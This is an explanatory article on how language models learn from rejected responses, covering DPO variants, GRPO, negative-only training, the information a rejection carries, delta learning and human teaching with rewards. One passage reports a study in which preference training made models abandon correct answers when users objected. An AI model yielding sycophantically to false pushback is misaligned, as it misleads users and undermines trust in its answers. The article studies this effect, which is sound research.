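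*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the push against the dispreferred response, but only once the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses passes a target that grows with their length. The method was used to train models that read images. On a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, DPO lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. The paper presents the method as a fix for likelihood displacement, but under DPO its preferred responses only fell from a peak earlier in training, and they still ended up more likely than under the reference model.

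Pipano and colleagues change the measure of distance from the reference model. If t is a response's probability divided by its original probability, DPO scores the response by log t, and their method, SquaredPO, scores it by (log t)/t. If the preferred response keeps its original probability, DPO must make the dispreferred response about 485 million times less likely to reach a gap of 20 between their scores, while SquaredPO must make it only about nine times less likely. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those it wrote before training.

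| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate | SquaredPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its 51% win rate is hardly an improvement on the original model. Its preferred responses still lost probability, though less than DPO's. Of the preferred responses that lost probability during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The researchers prove that a divergence must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting it is enough.

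Filtering doesn't always help, either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, removed pairs whose two responses had similar log-probabilities under the reference model, a cruder criterion than CHES. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate only from 32.6% to 32.9%. They then used the removed pairs in ComPO, a method that tries many small random changes to the model's last layer, checks whether each one makes the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, and combines the results into an update. This brought the win rate to 35.8%. The same procedure raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate from 24.1% to 26.2% but lowered its score on a harder benchmark from 14.4% to 10.5%.

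### Correct answers in reinforcement learning

GRPO raises the probability of correct answers to a question and lowers that of incorrect ones, so the two changes can interfere in the same way, even though GRPO doesn't use fixed pairs. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They gave models mathematics questions, sampled eight answers to each, applied a single GRPO update and measured the probability of the correct answers again. Some had become only slightly more likely, and others had become less likely. When the researchers left the incorrect answers out of the update, the correct ones usually gained much more probability.

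The affected questions tended to have incorrect answers that were almost right, or right but in the wrong format. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. An incorrect answer lists the primes correctly, then drops 29 and counts eight instead of nine. Training penalises the whole answer, including terms such as "prime" and "intersection" that a correct answer also needs.

Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on the tokens in incorrect answers that most held back the correct ones, using the method for GRPO described in the previous section. This raised one model's average over five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 41.9%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 33.9% to 36.3%. Discarding the incorrect answers altogether lowered the first model's average to 39.8%, and Ren suggests that penalties may help a model explore other solutions.

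The effect can be much worse in agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models to answer questions with a search engine, and ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 updates in all of them. Late in training, about 60% of the failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful one, so GRPO was penalising a correct first step. The search results also contain text the model wouldn't have written, which lowers the probability of whatever it writes next and makes the penalties more disruptive. When the researchers added a term that counteracts any fall in the probability of a step from a successful attempt, training stayed stable. A 7-billion-parameter model then reached an average score of 48.0%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO at its best before it collapsed.

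### When displacement does no harm

Many models improve even as the preferred responses in their training data become less likely. Razin and colleagues accept that this displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. A preferred response is one of many equally good answers, so a model can become less likely to produce that exact wording without getting worse at the task.

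Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the fall. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had risen or fallen by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token stays as likely as before. This helps explain how DPO could improve their Llama model's win rate despite the displacement. However, the same model lost 3.3 points on the general tests.

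Nobody can yet predict in general which responses will gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues could identify the harm in their refusal experiment because they could sort every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The reward isn't a reliable warning. In the search agents, it kept rising for about 60 updates while the correct responses were losing probability, and started to fall only shortly before the collapse.

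## Can a model improve from rejections alone?

Most preference training penalizes some responses while rewarding better ones, which makes it hard to tell how much the model learns from the penalties. Several research groups have therefore trained models on rejected responses alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. One version of the training, negative sample reinforcement, discarded the correct solutions and lowered the probability of the wrong ones. Another, positive sample reinforcement, discarded the wrong solutions and raised the probability of the correct ones. The model then wrote new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

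They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. A model that succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is. Pass@256 shows whether it can find the answer at all, and it suffers if training makes the model write the same solution every time.

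The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. AIME 2025 is a much harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

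With one attempt per problem, training on wrong solutions scored within one percentage point of GRPO, and it didn't reduce the variety of the model's answers as training on correct solutions did. The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME 2025 results, where the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem out of 30.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. Penalizing wrong solutions raised its MATH score to 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, and GRPO raised it to 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on correct solutions didn't help. But before this training, the model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking mode on, so the penalties had brought out an ability it already had.

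The researchers conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than introduce entirely new behaviour. In the first table, pass@256 on MATH was 96.9% both before and after training, which fits this conclusion well. The model learned to solve in one attempt problems that had previously taken it many. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with automatic checks in general, finding that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

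### Rejecting every mistake

A single rejection moves probability towards the most likely remaining answer, whether it is right or wrong. Rejecting every wrong answer each time the model gives it has a different effect. Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to "Melbourne" than to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. The table shows how the logits change with a step size of 1.

| Response | Probability | One rejection of "Sydney" | Average change when a checker rejects every wrong answer |
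|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.075 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.045 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.128 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.008 |

After the single rejection, "Melbourne" gains the most. In the last column, only "Canberra" gains, because the model sometimes gives the other wrong answers and the checker rejects those too.

This follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Averaged over the model's own responses, the gradient of the log-probability is

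Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The part of this sum from wrong answers must therefore be equal and opposite to the part from correct ones, so penalising every wrong answer moves the model, on average, in the same direction as rewarding every correct one. Training never labels "Canberra" as right, but the model can learn this by elimination if a checker rejects every other answer.

Elimination works only if the judge looks at every answer. BlenderBot's users gave a thumbs-down to about 6% of the bad messages, so Meta could infer little from the absence of one. The model must also sometimes give the right answer. If p is the probability of "Canberra", its logit rises by p(1 − p), which is 0.128 when p is 0.15 but only 0.001 when p is 0.001.

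If the two kinds of training are equivalent on average, their different results probably come from the small number of samples and from using each batch for several updates. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, positive-only training still raises the probability of those particular solutions. Negative-only training doesn't change the model in that case, but it is the only one of the two that does when all eight are wrong. Zhu and colleagues tracked the model's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy dropped quickly in positive-only training and stayed close to its original level in negative-only training.

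### The trouble with Qwen

Both these models belong to the Qwen family, and Qwen's mathematics models can improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual check with worse ones. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
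|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

If a model gets better at mathematics when training rewards its mistakes, then improvement after training that penalises those mistakes is weak evidence that the model learned from them. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed at the same level or got worse when training rewarded their mistakes.

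Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In a later version of the paper, they attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. With that limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 has to stop at 0.012, but one at 0.90 never reaches the upper limit because a 20% rise would take it above 1. As a result, even random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

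Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of the text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat format lowers the model's scores before reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to the format. Zhu and colleagues also used a chat format.

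The review also describes a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more, and leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the starting model itself affects the outcome. Two versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of pretraining produced different results after training on identical responses with identical random rewards.

AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5-Math, so memorised problems can't explain the model's gains on it, but those gains are small. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and Zhu and colleagues raised it by 3.9 points with negative-only training. The set-ups differ, so these results are only roughly comparable.

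The best evidence that negative-only training does more than this comes from Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025). In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, they trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on fairly easy problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 68.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 20.6% | 67.8% |
| Wrong solutions only | 22.5% | 69.7% |
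| Both (GRPO) | 23.3% | 69.5% |

Shao and colleagues generally found no gains when they trained the same Llama model with spurious rewards, so the improvement here probably depends on which answers the training penalised. A run that penalised randomly chosen answers would settle whether it does. Pass@256 again hardly changed, as expected if the training only makes existing abilities more reliable.

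### Near-misses

Models may learn more from some wrong answers than from others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, using multiple-choice school science questions. In one question, about what a flower can become, the correct option is "a fruit" and one of the wrong options is "a leaf".

One method trains a copy of a model to imitate correct answers and a second copy to imitate wrong ones. At test time, it scores each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second, and chooses the option with the highest score. Because both copies learn by imitation, neither is trained to lower the probability of any answer, which can ruin a model when it continues without limit.

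Training on 6,615 correct answers raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%. Subtracting the second copy, which was trained on wrong answers, raised it to 81.2%. Most of that gain came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The jump was similar when the untrained model replaced the first copy, so the correct answers were barely needed. A smaller Llama model went from 52.2% to 54.9% with correct answers alone and to 73.2% with both correct and wrong answers.

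Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Plausible ones taken from the same question worked best, and answers to other science questions worked less well. Text unrelated to science, such as "is playing the piano", still brought accuracy to about 70%.

A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed to answer a different set of questions, so the researchers infer that the model already contained those facts but gave too much probability to plausible falsehoods. The second copy's results support this inference, because it made correct answers to the test questions less likely even though its training data had no correct answers as examples of what to avoid.

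The jump may also have come from the second copy learning how test writers phrase wrong options. Subtraction may also help by removing the advantage of answers that are just common phrases, which would explain why unrelated text worked at all. If so, the 11 points between 70% and 81% are a better measure of what near-misses add. The method can't easily generate text, so it doesn't show whether near-misses would help as much in ordinary training.

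### What the anchor does

An older approach from Google DeepMind works with only rejected examples, provided that the policy stays near a reference model. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from the policy they would like to end up with. It should give each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × (1 − probability that the response is bad)

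If the reference model gives "Sydney" 0.50, "Canberra" 0.30, "Melbourne" 0.15 and "I don't know" 0.05, and only "Sydney" counts as bad, the target gives the other three 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which keeps their original proportions. Five plain penalties on "Sydney", by contrast, raised "Canberra" to 0.93 and left 0.07 for everything else.

Training a policy to match the target amounts to maximising

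−(average log-probability of rejected responses) − β × KL(reference, policy)

Unlike the usual KL penalty, which averages over the policy's responses, this one averages over the reference model's responses. It therefore grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of those responses approaches zero.

This is why the method needs the anchor. In the example, the terms involving "Sydney" add up to (0.5β − 1) × log p(Sydney). With β at 1, this is −0.5 × log p(Sydney), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the probability down, as it would with no anchor. With β at 2, the terms cancel and the policy reaches the target exactly. With β at 4, the anchor is too strong, and "Sydney" keeps a probability of one third. The ideal β is 1 divided by the share of responses that are bad.

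Abdolmaleki and colleagues simplified this to one constant for all prompts. They used a β of 2 when training on rejected examples alone, usually with half of the samples rejected. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, learning was effective only with a β above 1. Training on accepted examples alone worked with no anchor.

The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2B, a small language model. Gemma wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the bottom two counted as rejected. Gemma improved from these rejections alone, but more slowly than when it also learned from the top two.

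Maximising the second term means imitating the reference model's responses, so the anchor isn't neutral. Any good behaviour that remains after the penalties comes from the reference model. In an experiment that illustrates this, researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects with a robot, and labelled steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
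| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate only the steps labelled good | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts, penalise the bad steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The penalties more than tripled the reward, but they worked by cancelling the bad parts of recordings that also showed the robot how to stack. The researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect large.

### Where the penalties lead

One helpful step doesn't guarantee that hundreds of them go anywhere in particular. Wang and colleagues tested whether earlier updates had moved a model towards its final responses, the endpoints. Their method, called endpoint probing, computes

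score = (gradient of the endpoint loss) · (gradient of the negative part of the loss)

The endpoint loss is minus the average log-probability of the final responses. A positive score means a small step on the negative part alone would make those responses more likely. In a check on DPO and PPO, the scores matched the actual effect of a step almost perfectly.

The score stayed positive throughout with negative preference optimisation, which suggests that penalties alone can steer a model towards a stable target. But the researchers didn't examine negative-only training on mathematics, and a model moving steadily towards gibberish would also get a positive score.

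Penalties steered the model less consistently when training also included positive examples. Early in DPO, they pushed the model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts away from where training eventually took it. They still seem to have been useful, because removing them at that stage lowered the model's win rate. In PPO and GRPO, penalties mostly offset the positive updates, which may keep the model trying alternatives.

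Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a version of DPO that starts with most of the weight on preferred responses and gradually moves it to rejected ones. It beat ordinary DPO on every model they tested.

### Why stored rejections are riskier

The argument from elimination depends on rejecting answers the model has just written. Training on a stored dataset keeps penalising old mistakes, but the dataset contains no rejections of the new ones that replace them.

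Early stopping, a baseline or a KL penalty can limit the damage from endlessly lowering the probability of rejected responses, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that each works by partly or completely ignoring those responses.

In an experiment in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on stored responses was stable only when good responses earned a reward and bad ones had no effect. With freshly written responses, this scheme was the least stable, and mixing rewards with penalties was the most stable.

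In principle, developers can correct for old data by multiplying each response's weight by its current probability divided by its probability when it was written. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that only two of the methods it analyses leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it: this correction applied to whole responses, and a KL penalty with a particular baseline. The correction is hard to use on long texts because the changes in each token's probability multiply together. If each of 500 tokens has become 5% more likely, the response's weight is multiplied by about 39 billion.

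Companies usually store thumbs-down labels until they have enough to train on. By then, the model that wrote the responses may be several versions old, so training on the rejections alone would be a poor use of them.

### When penalties stop helping

Training on rejections alone may not work even with fresh samples and a reliable checker. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the negative-only training on three models with a different set of mathematics problems.

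| Starting model | Result of training on wrong solutions only |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both kinds |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No steady progress, and eventually garbled characters |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse |

The third model had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger one, and training on correct solutions alone harmed it too. Tang and colleagues blame the second model's result on training that kept moving probability away from likely tokens, because some of that probability ended up on irrelevant ones. They also found that negative-only training produced the most phrases the model hadn't written before, and they take this as a sign of discovery. But their measure counts any new phrase, so garbled text would raise it as well.

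Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, with performance declining noticeably after hundreds of updates. They trained without anchoring the model to a reference model, which they found worked better. They relied on small steps, clipping and fresh samples to keep the model stable, but these only delayed the decline.

Including correct solutions at a reduced weight can help. When Zhu and colleagues added them back at a tenth of the weight, the decline disappeared. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 76.6% on MATH at one attempt and 96.7% at 256, roughly matching the best result in each column of the first table. Tang and colleagues got their best results with correct solutions at half the weight of wrong ones.

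But the right balance depends on how often the model succeeds. When Peng and colleagues used the one-tenth recipe to train Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, the share it solved at one attempt fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. Training on correct solutions alone raised it to 27.3%, and GRPO raised it to 34.0%. When 97 attempts in 100 fail, one more failure rules out very little, but the model can learn to repeat a rare success.

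## Does a rejection say what should be done instead?

A user who rejects "Sydney" as the capital of Australia rules out one answer. "Canberra" is consistent with that rejection, but so are "Perth", an unrelated recipe and an empty reply. The instruction "answer Canberra" would leave only one option. If a rejection only rules out an answer, a model that improves after receiving it must have got the right answer from somewhere else.

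### Measuring a rejection in bits

Information theory can measure the difference. A verdict that had probability P before the judge gave it carries −log₂ P bits. Suppose that exactly one of n equally likely answers is right and the judge makes no mistakes. The model's answer then had a 1/n chance of acceptance, so

acceptance = log₂ n bits

rejection = log₂ (n / (n − 1)) bits

| Candidates | Rejection | Acceptance |
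|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | about 10 bits |

With four candidates, three rejections in a row give 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit of information, which add up to the 2 bits given by one acceptance. With a thousand candidates, it would take 999 rejections to give as much information as one acceptance.

A rejection is as informative as an acceptance when the answer had an even chance of being right. If the answer was more likely right than wrong, the rejection is more informative. Rejecting an answer with a 90% chance of being right carries 3.3 bits, while accepting it carries only 0.15. But these bits measure how much the verdict should change a learner's beliefs, not how close it brings the learner to the right answer. Suppose the other 10% was spread evenly over a thousand answers. The learner's uncertainty about the right answer rises from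 about 1.5 bits before the rejection to about 10 afterwards, because its best guess has been ruled out and the thousand remaining answers are equally likely.

Unreliable judges reduce the information further. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, and a user rejects every wrong answer but also half of the right ones. A thumbs-down then lowers the chance that "Sydney" is right from 25% to only 14%, and it carries 0.05 bits of information, compared with 0.42 bits if the user never rejected a right answer.

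A negative statement is more informative when it rules out more of the plausible options. If Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Alice Springs are equally likely candidates, "the capital isn't on the coast" rules out two of them and provides one bit of information. At a T-junction, "don't turn left" is a complete instruction to a driver who has to turn. A thumbs-down on a paragraph strictly rules out only that exact text. To be useful, it has to count against similar responses as well, and the click doesn't show whether they should be similar in the city they name, their tone or their length.

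### What remains after elimination

One objection to this argument is that probabilities must sum to one, so other answers gain whatever "Sydney" loses. For a learner that treats its probabilities as beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the exact amounts:

P(answer, after the rejection) ∝ P(answer) × P(rejection, if that answer is right)

With a reliable judge, the last factor is 0 for "Sydney" and 1 for the other answers. In the running example, the other answers together held half of the probability, so the probability of each one doubles.

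Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a method called Advise that allows for mistaken judges. If C is the chance that a judgement is correct, and d is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of rejections, the chance that the action is good is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The agent multiplies this by the probability it would otherwise have given the action, then rescales. The table shows the results of this method for the four answers, with C at 0.8, alongside the results of gradient steps of size 1.

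| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bayes' rule, reliable judge | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Advise, one rejection | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One gradient step | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Advise, five rejections | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Five gradient steps | 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

After one rejection, the two methods nearly agree. After five, both have cut "Sydney" to the same level, but they differ on the other answers. Rejecting "Sydney" is no evidence for "Canberra" over "Melbourne", so under Bayes' rule "Canberra" stays exactly twice as likely as "Melbourne". The gradient steps make it more than 15 times as likely. They also cut "I don't know" to a fifth of its starting probability, whereas Bayes' rule would double it. In this example, the extra confidence happens to favour the right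 city.

Any information about what to do instead comes from the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it had already learned. A rejection removes one answer and leaves the rest in the order set by the prior. If a thousand answers start out equally likely, rejecting one leaves 999 equally likely answers.

Even the Bayesian figures are idealised, because a policy's probabilities measure how often the model gives each answer, which may differ from how likely that answer is to be right. A model that outputs "Sydney" half the time may be reproducing a common mistake in its training data.

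### A direction from two weak responses

A preference pair adds a second response, and if that response is "Canberra", the data contain the right answer. Pairs can also help when neither response is as good as what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses alone.

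They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. They trained a small Llama model either to imitate responses with three headings or, with DPO, to prefer some responses to others.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 to 3 | 6.1 |

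No response in the preference pairs had more than three headings, but the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. The contrast between preferred and rejected responses pushed it towards more headings without setting a limit.

In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. A model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 57.5, wrote all the preferred responses, and one with 1.5 billion, which averaged 45.8, wrote all the rejected ones. The researchers assumed that the larger of these two models wrote better responses and did not compare them. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge.

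In another experiment, the rejected responses were essential. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a set of eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the preferred responses, which came from weaker models, but rose slightly to 64.5 when it was trained on the same responses paired with worse ones.

To explain how this can work, Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a list of weights. Let θ* be the ideal weights, and θ_c and θ_r the weights of a better and a worse teacher, all scaled to length 1. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves the student's weights, on average, in the direction θ_c − θ_r. The part of this movement that points towards the ideal weights is

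θ* · θ_c − θ* · θ_r

which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate. Teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% have dot products of 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference is 0.28, even if the student is already 80% accurate. The update also contains the teachers' errors, but with many weights these rarely line up with the student's own errors. For these accuracies, the researchers calculate that more than 2,000 weights are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student.

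Some contrasts made Tülu worse, such as when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect this hurt Tülu because both were much better than what it would have written.

*Olmo 3* (2025) used the method after finding that further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made its model worse. It paired that reasoning with much weaker attempts by Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. This raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7, and on a coding benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1, but its scores on an easier mathematics test and on following instructions each fell by two points. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same dataset for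 a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Accuracy fell at first, and the pairs helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among those parts.

### What else the direction contains

The direction between two sets of responses includes every consistent difference between them, whether or not anyone wants the model to learn it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily style can give away the label. Suppose the model that writes the preferred responses uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share p_c of them, and the other model uses it in a share p_r. Guessing the preferred response from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

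½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 90% and 30%, the guess is right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on response pairs from several such combinations. Its scores fell by 0.14 points on average, while data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised them by 4.80. Using nine models to write the responses, without judging individual responses, worked better than using a single pair of models for three of the four models they trained. Geng and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models matched judged data when training a larger Olmo 2 model. The two studies used different models to write the responses and mostly trained different models, so it isn't clear why their results disagree.

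Preference pairs can also teach a model unwanted behavior more serious than formatting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Training only on pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's gave a rate of 35%, while reversing those pairs gave 0.6%.

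The pairs rarely showed a model giving in to a user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. But the larger Qwen model gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the student seems to have picked up this difference from responses on other topics. Across 15 combinations of teachers, the ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't solve the problem.

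Whether the answers are correct can matter surprisingly little to the direction in which preference pairs move a model. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one model's solutions to mathematics problems to build pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. The trained model scored about 71.1% before DPO and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones improved on the starting model. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from running DPO on relevant text, regardless of which response in each pair is preferred. Training on randomly ordered pairs could test this.

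### Rewards and punishments as messages

People who reject a response often have a better one in mind, and a learner that knows how people give feedback might be able to infer it. Psychologists have two accounts of how teachers use rewards and punishments. In one, the teacher sets up incentives, and the learner does whatever earns the most reward. In the other, the teacher tells the learner whether an action was right and expects them to work out what the teacher wants.

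To tell the two apart, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had people train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach a house in the top right by walking up two tiles and right two, avoiding the four garden tiles. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1).

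Suppose a teacher praises a dog with +0.5 for each correct step and scolds it with −0.5 for each step that ends in the garden. Walking to the house earns 2 points. But the dog could also stop one tile short and return to the start through the garden. If the teacher praises it for leaving the garden, this loop has four praised steps and two scolded ones, and earns 1 point. Three laps earn more than walking to the house, and the dog can keep looping indefinitely. A learner that maximises reward and gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore never enter the house, while one that treats each reaction as a judgement of that step will learn the route.

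In the first experiment, each dog took a single step, and 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that would, on balance, reward a dog for walking in at least one kind of loop. In the second, 37 people each trained one dog over eight days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback. After two days of completing the task perfectly, it walked in a loop on the last day, and 24 participants still gave it more reward than punishment for doing so.

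Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, repeated the first experiment with two different scales, one with only physical feedback, such as shocks and treats, and one with only words. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of 40 who used the verbal one, so people seem to use even electric shocks as messages.

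Teachers used feedback differently. In the first experiment, 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently because the step was allowed. A learner that treated the second group's rewards as marking correct steps would be wrong about what those teachers wanted.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) points out another problem with treating feedback as a reward to maximise. On that view, the behaviour should fade when the reward stops. But a child whose mother encourages her to open a box may keep trying after the mother has left the room, because she learned from the encouragement that she was on the right track. Machines trained to maximise people's rewards have often unlearned what they were first taught.

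Ho and colleagues instead propose a learner that applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's possible goals. It estimates how likely the teacher's reaction would be under each goal, so it needs a model of how teachers react. With such a model, the learner can infer from a rejection what to do instead. Suppose a user rejects a response that says "Canberra" and then gives four paragraphs of history, and that before the click the user was equally likely to want a short answer or a long one. If people who want a short answer reject this response 40% of the time, and people who want a long one reject it 5% of the time, the chance that the user wanted a short answer rises to 89%. The thumbs-down is this informative because there are few plausible reasons for it. The learner would learn much less if the user might also have been in a bad mood or mistaken about the capital.

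### Feedback relative to expectations

Teachers also adjust to the learner. In the eight-day experiment, participants praised correct steps less as the dog improved. When Ho and colleagues later had the dog perform perfectly for seven days, praise fell further, and the average total for the loop was no longer clearly above zero.

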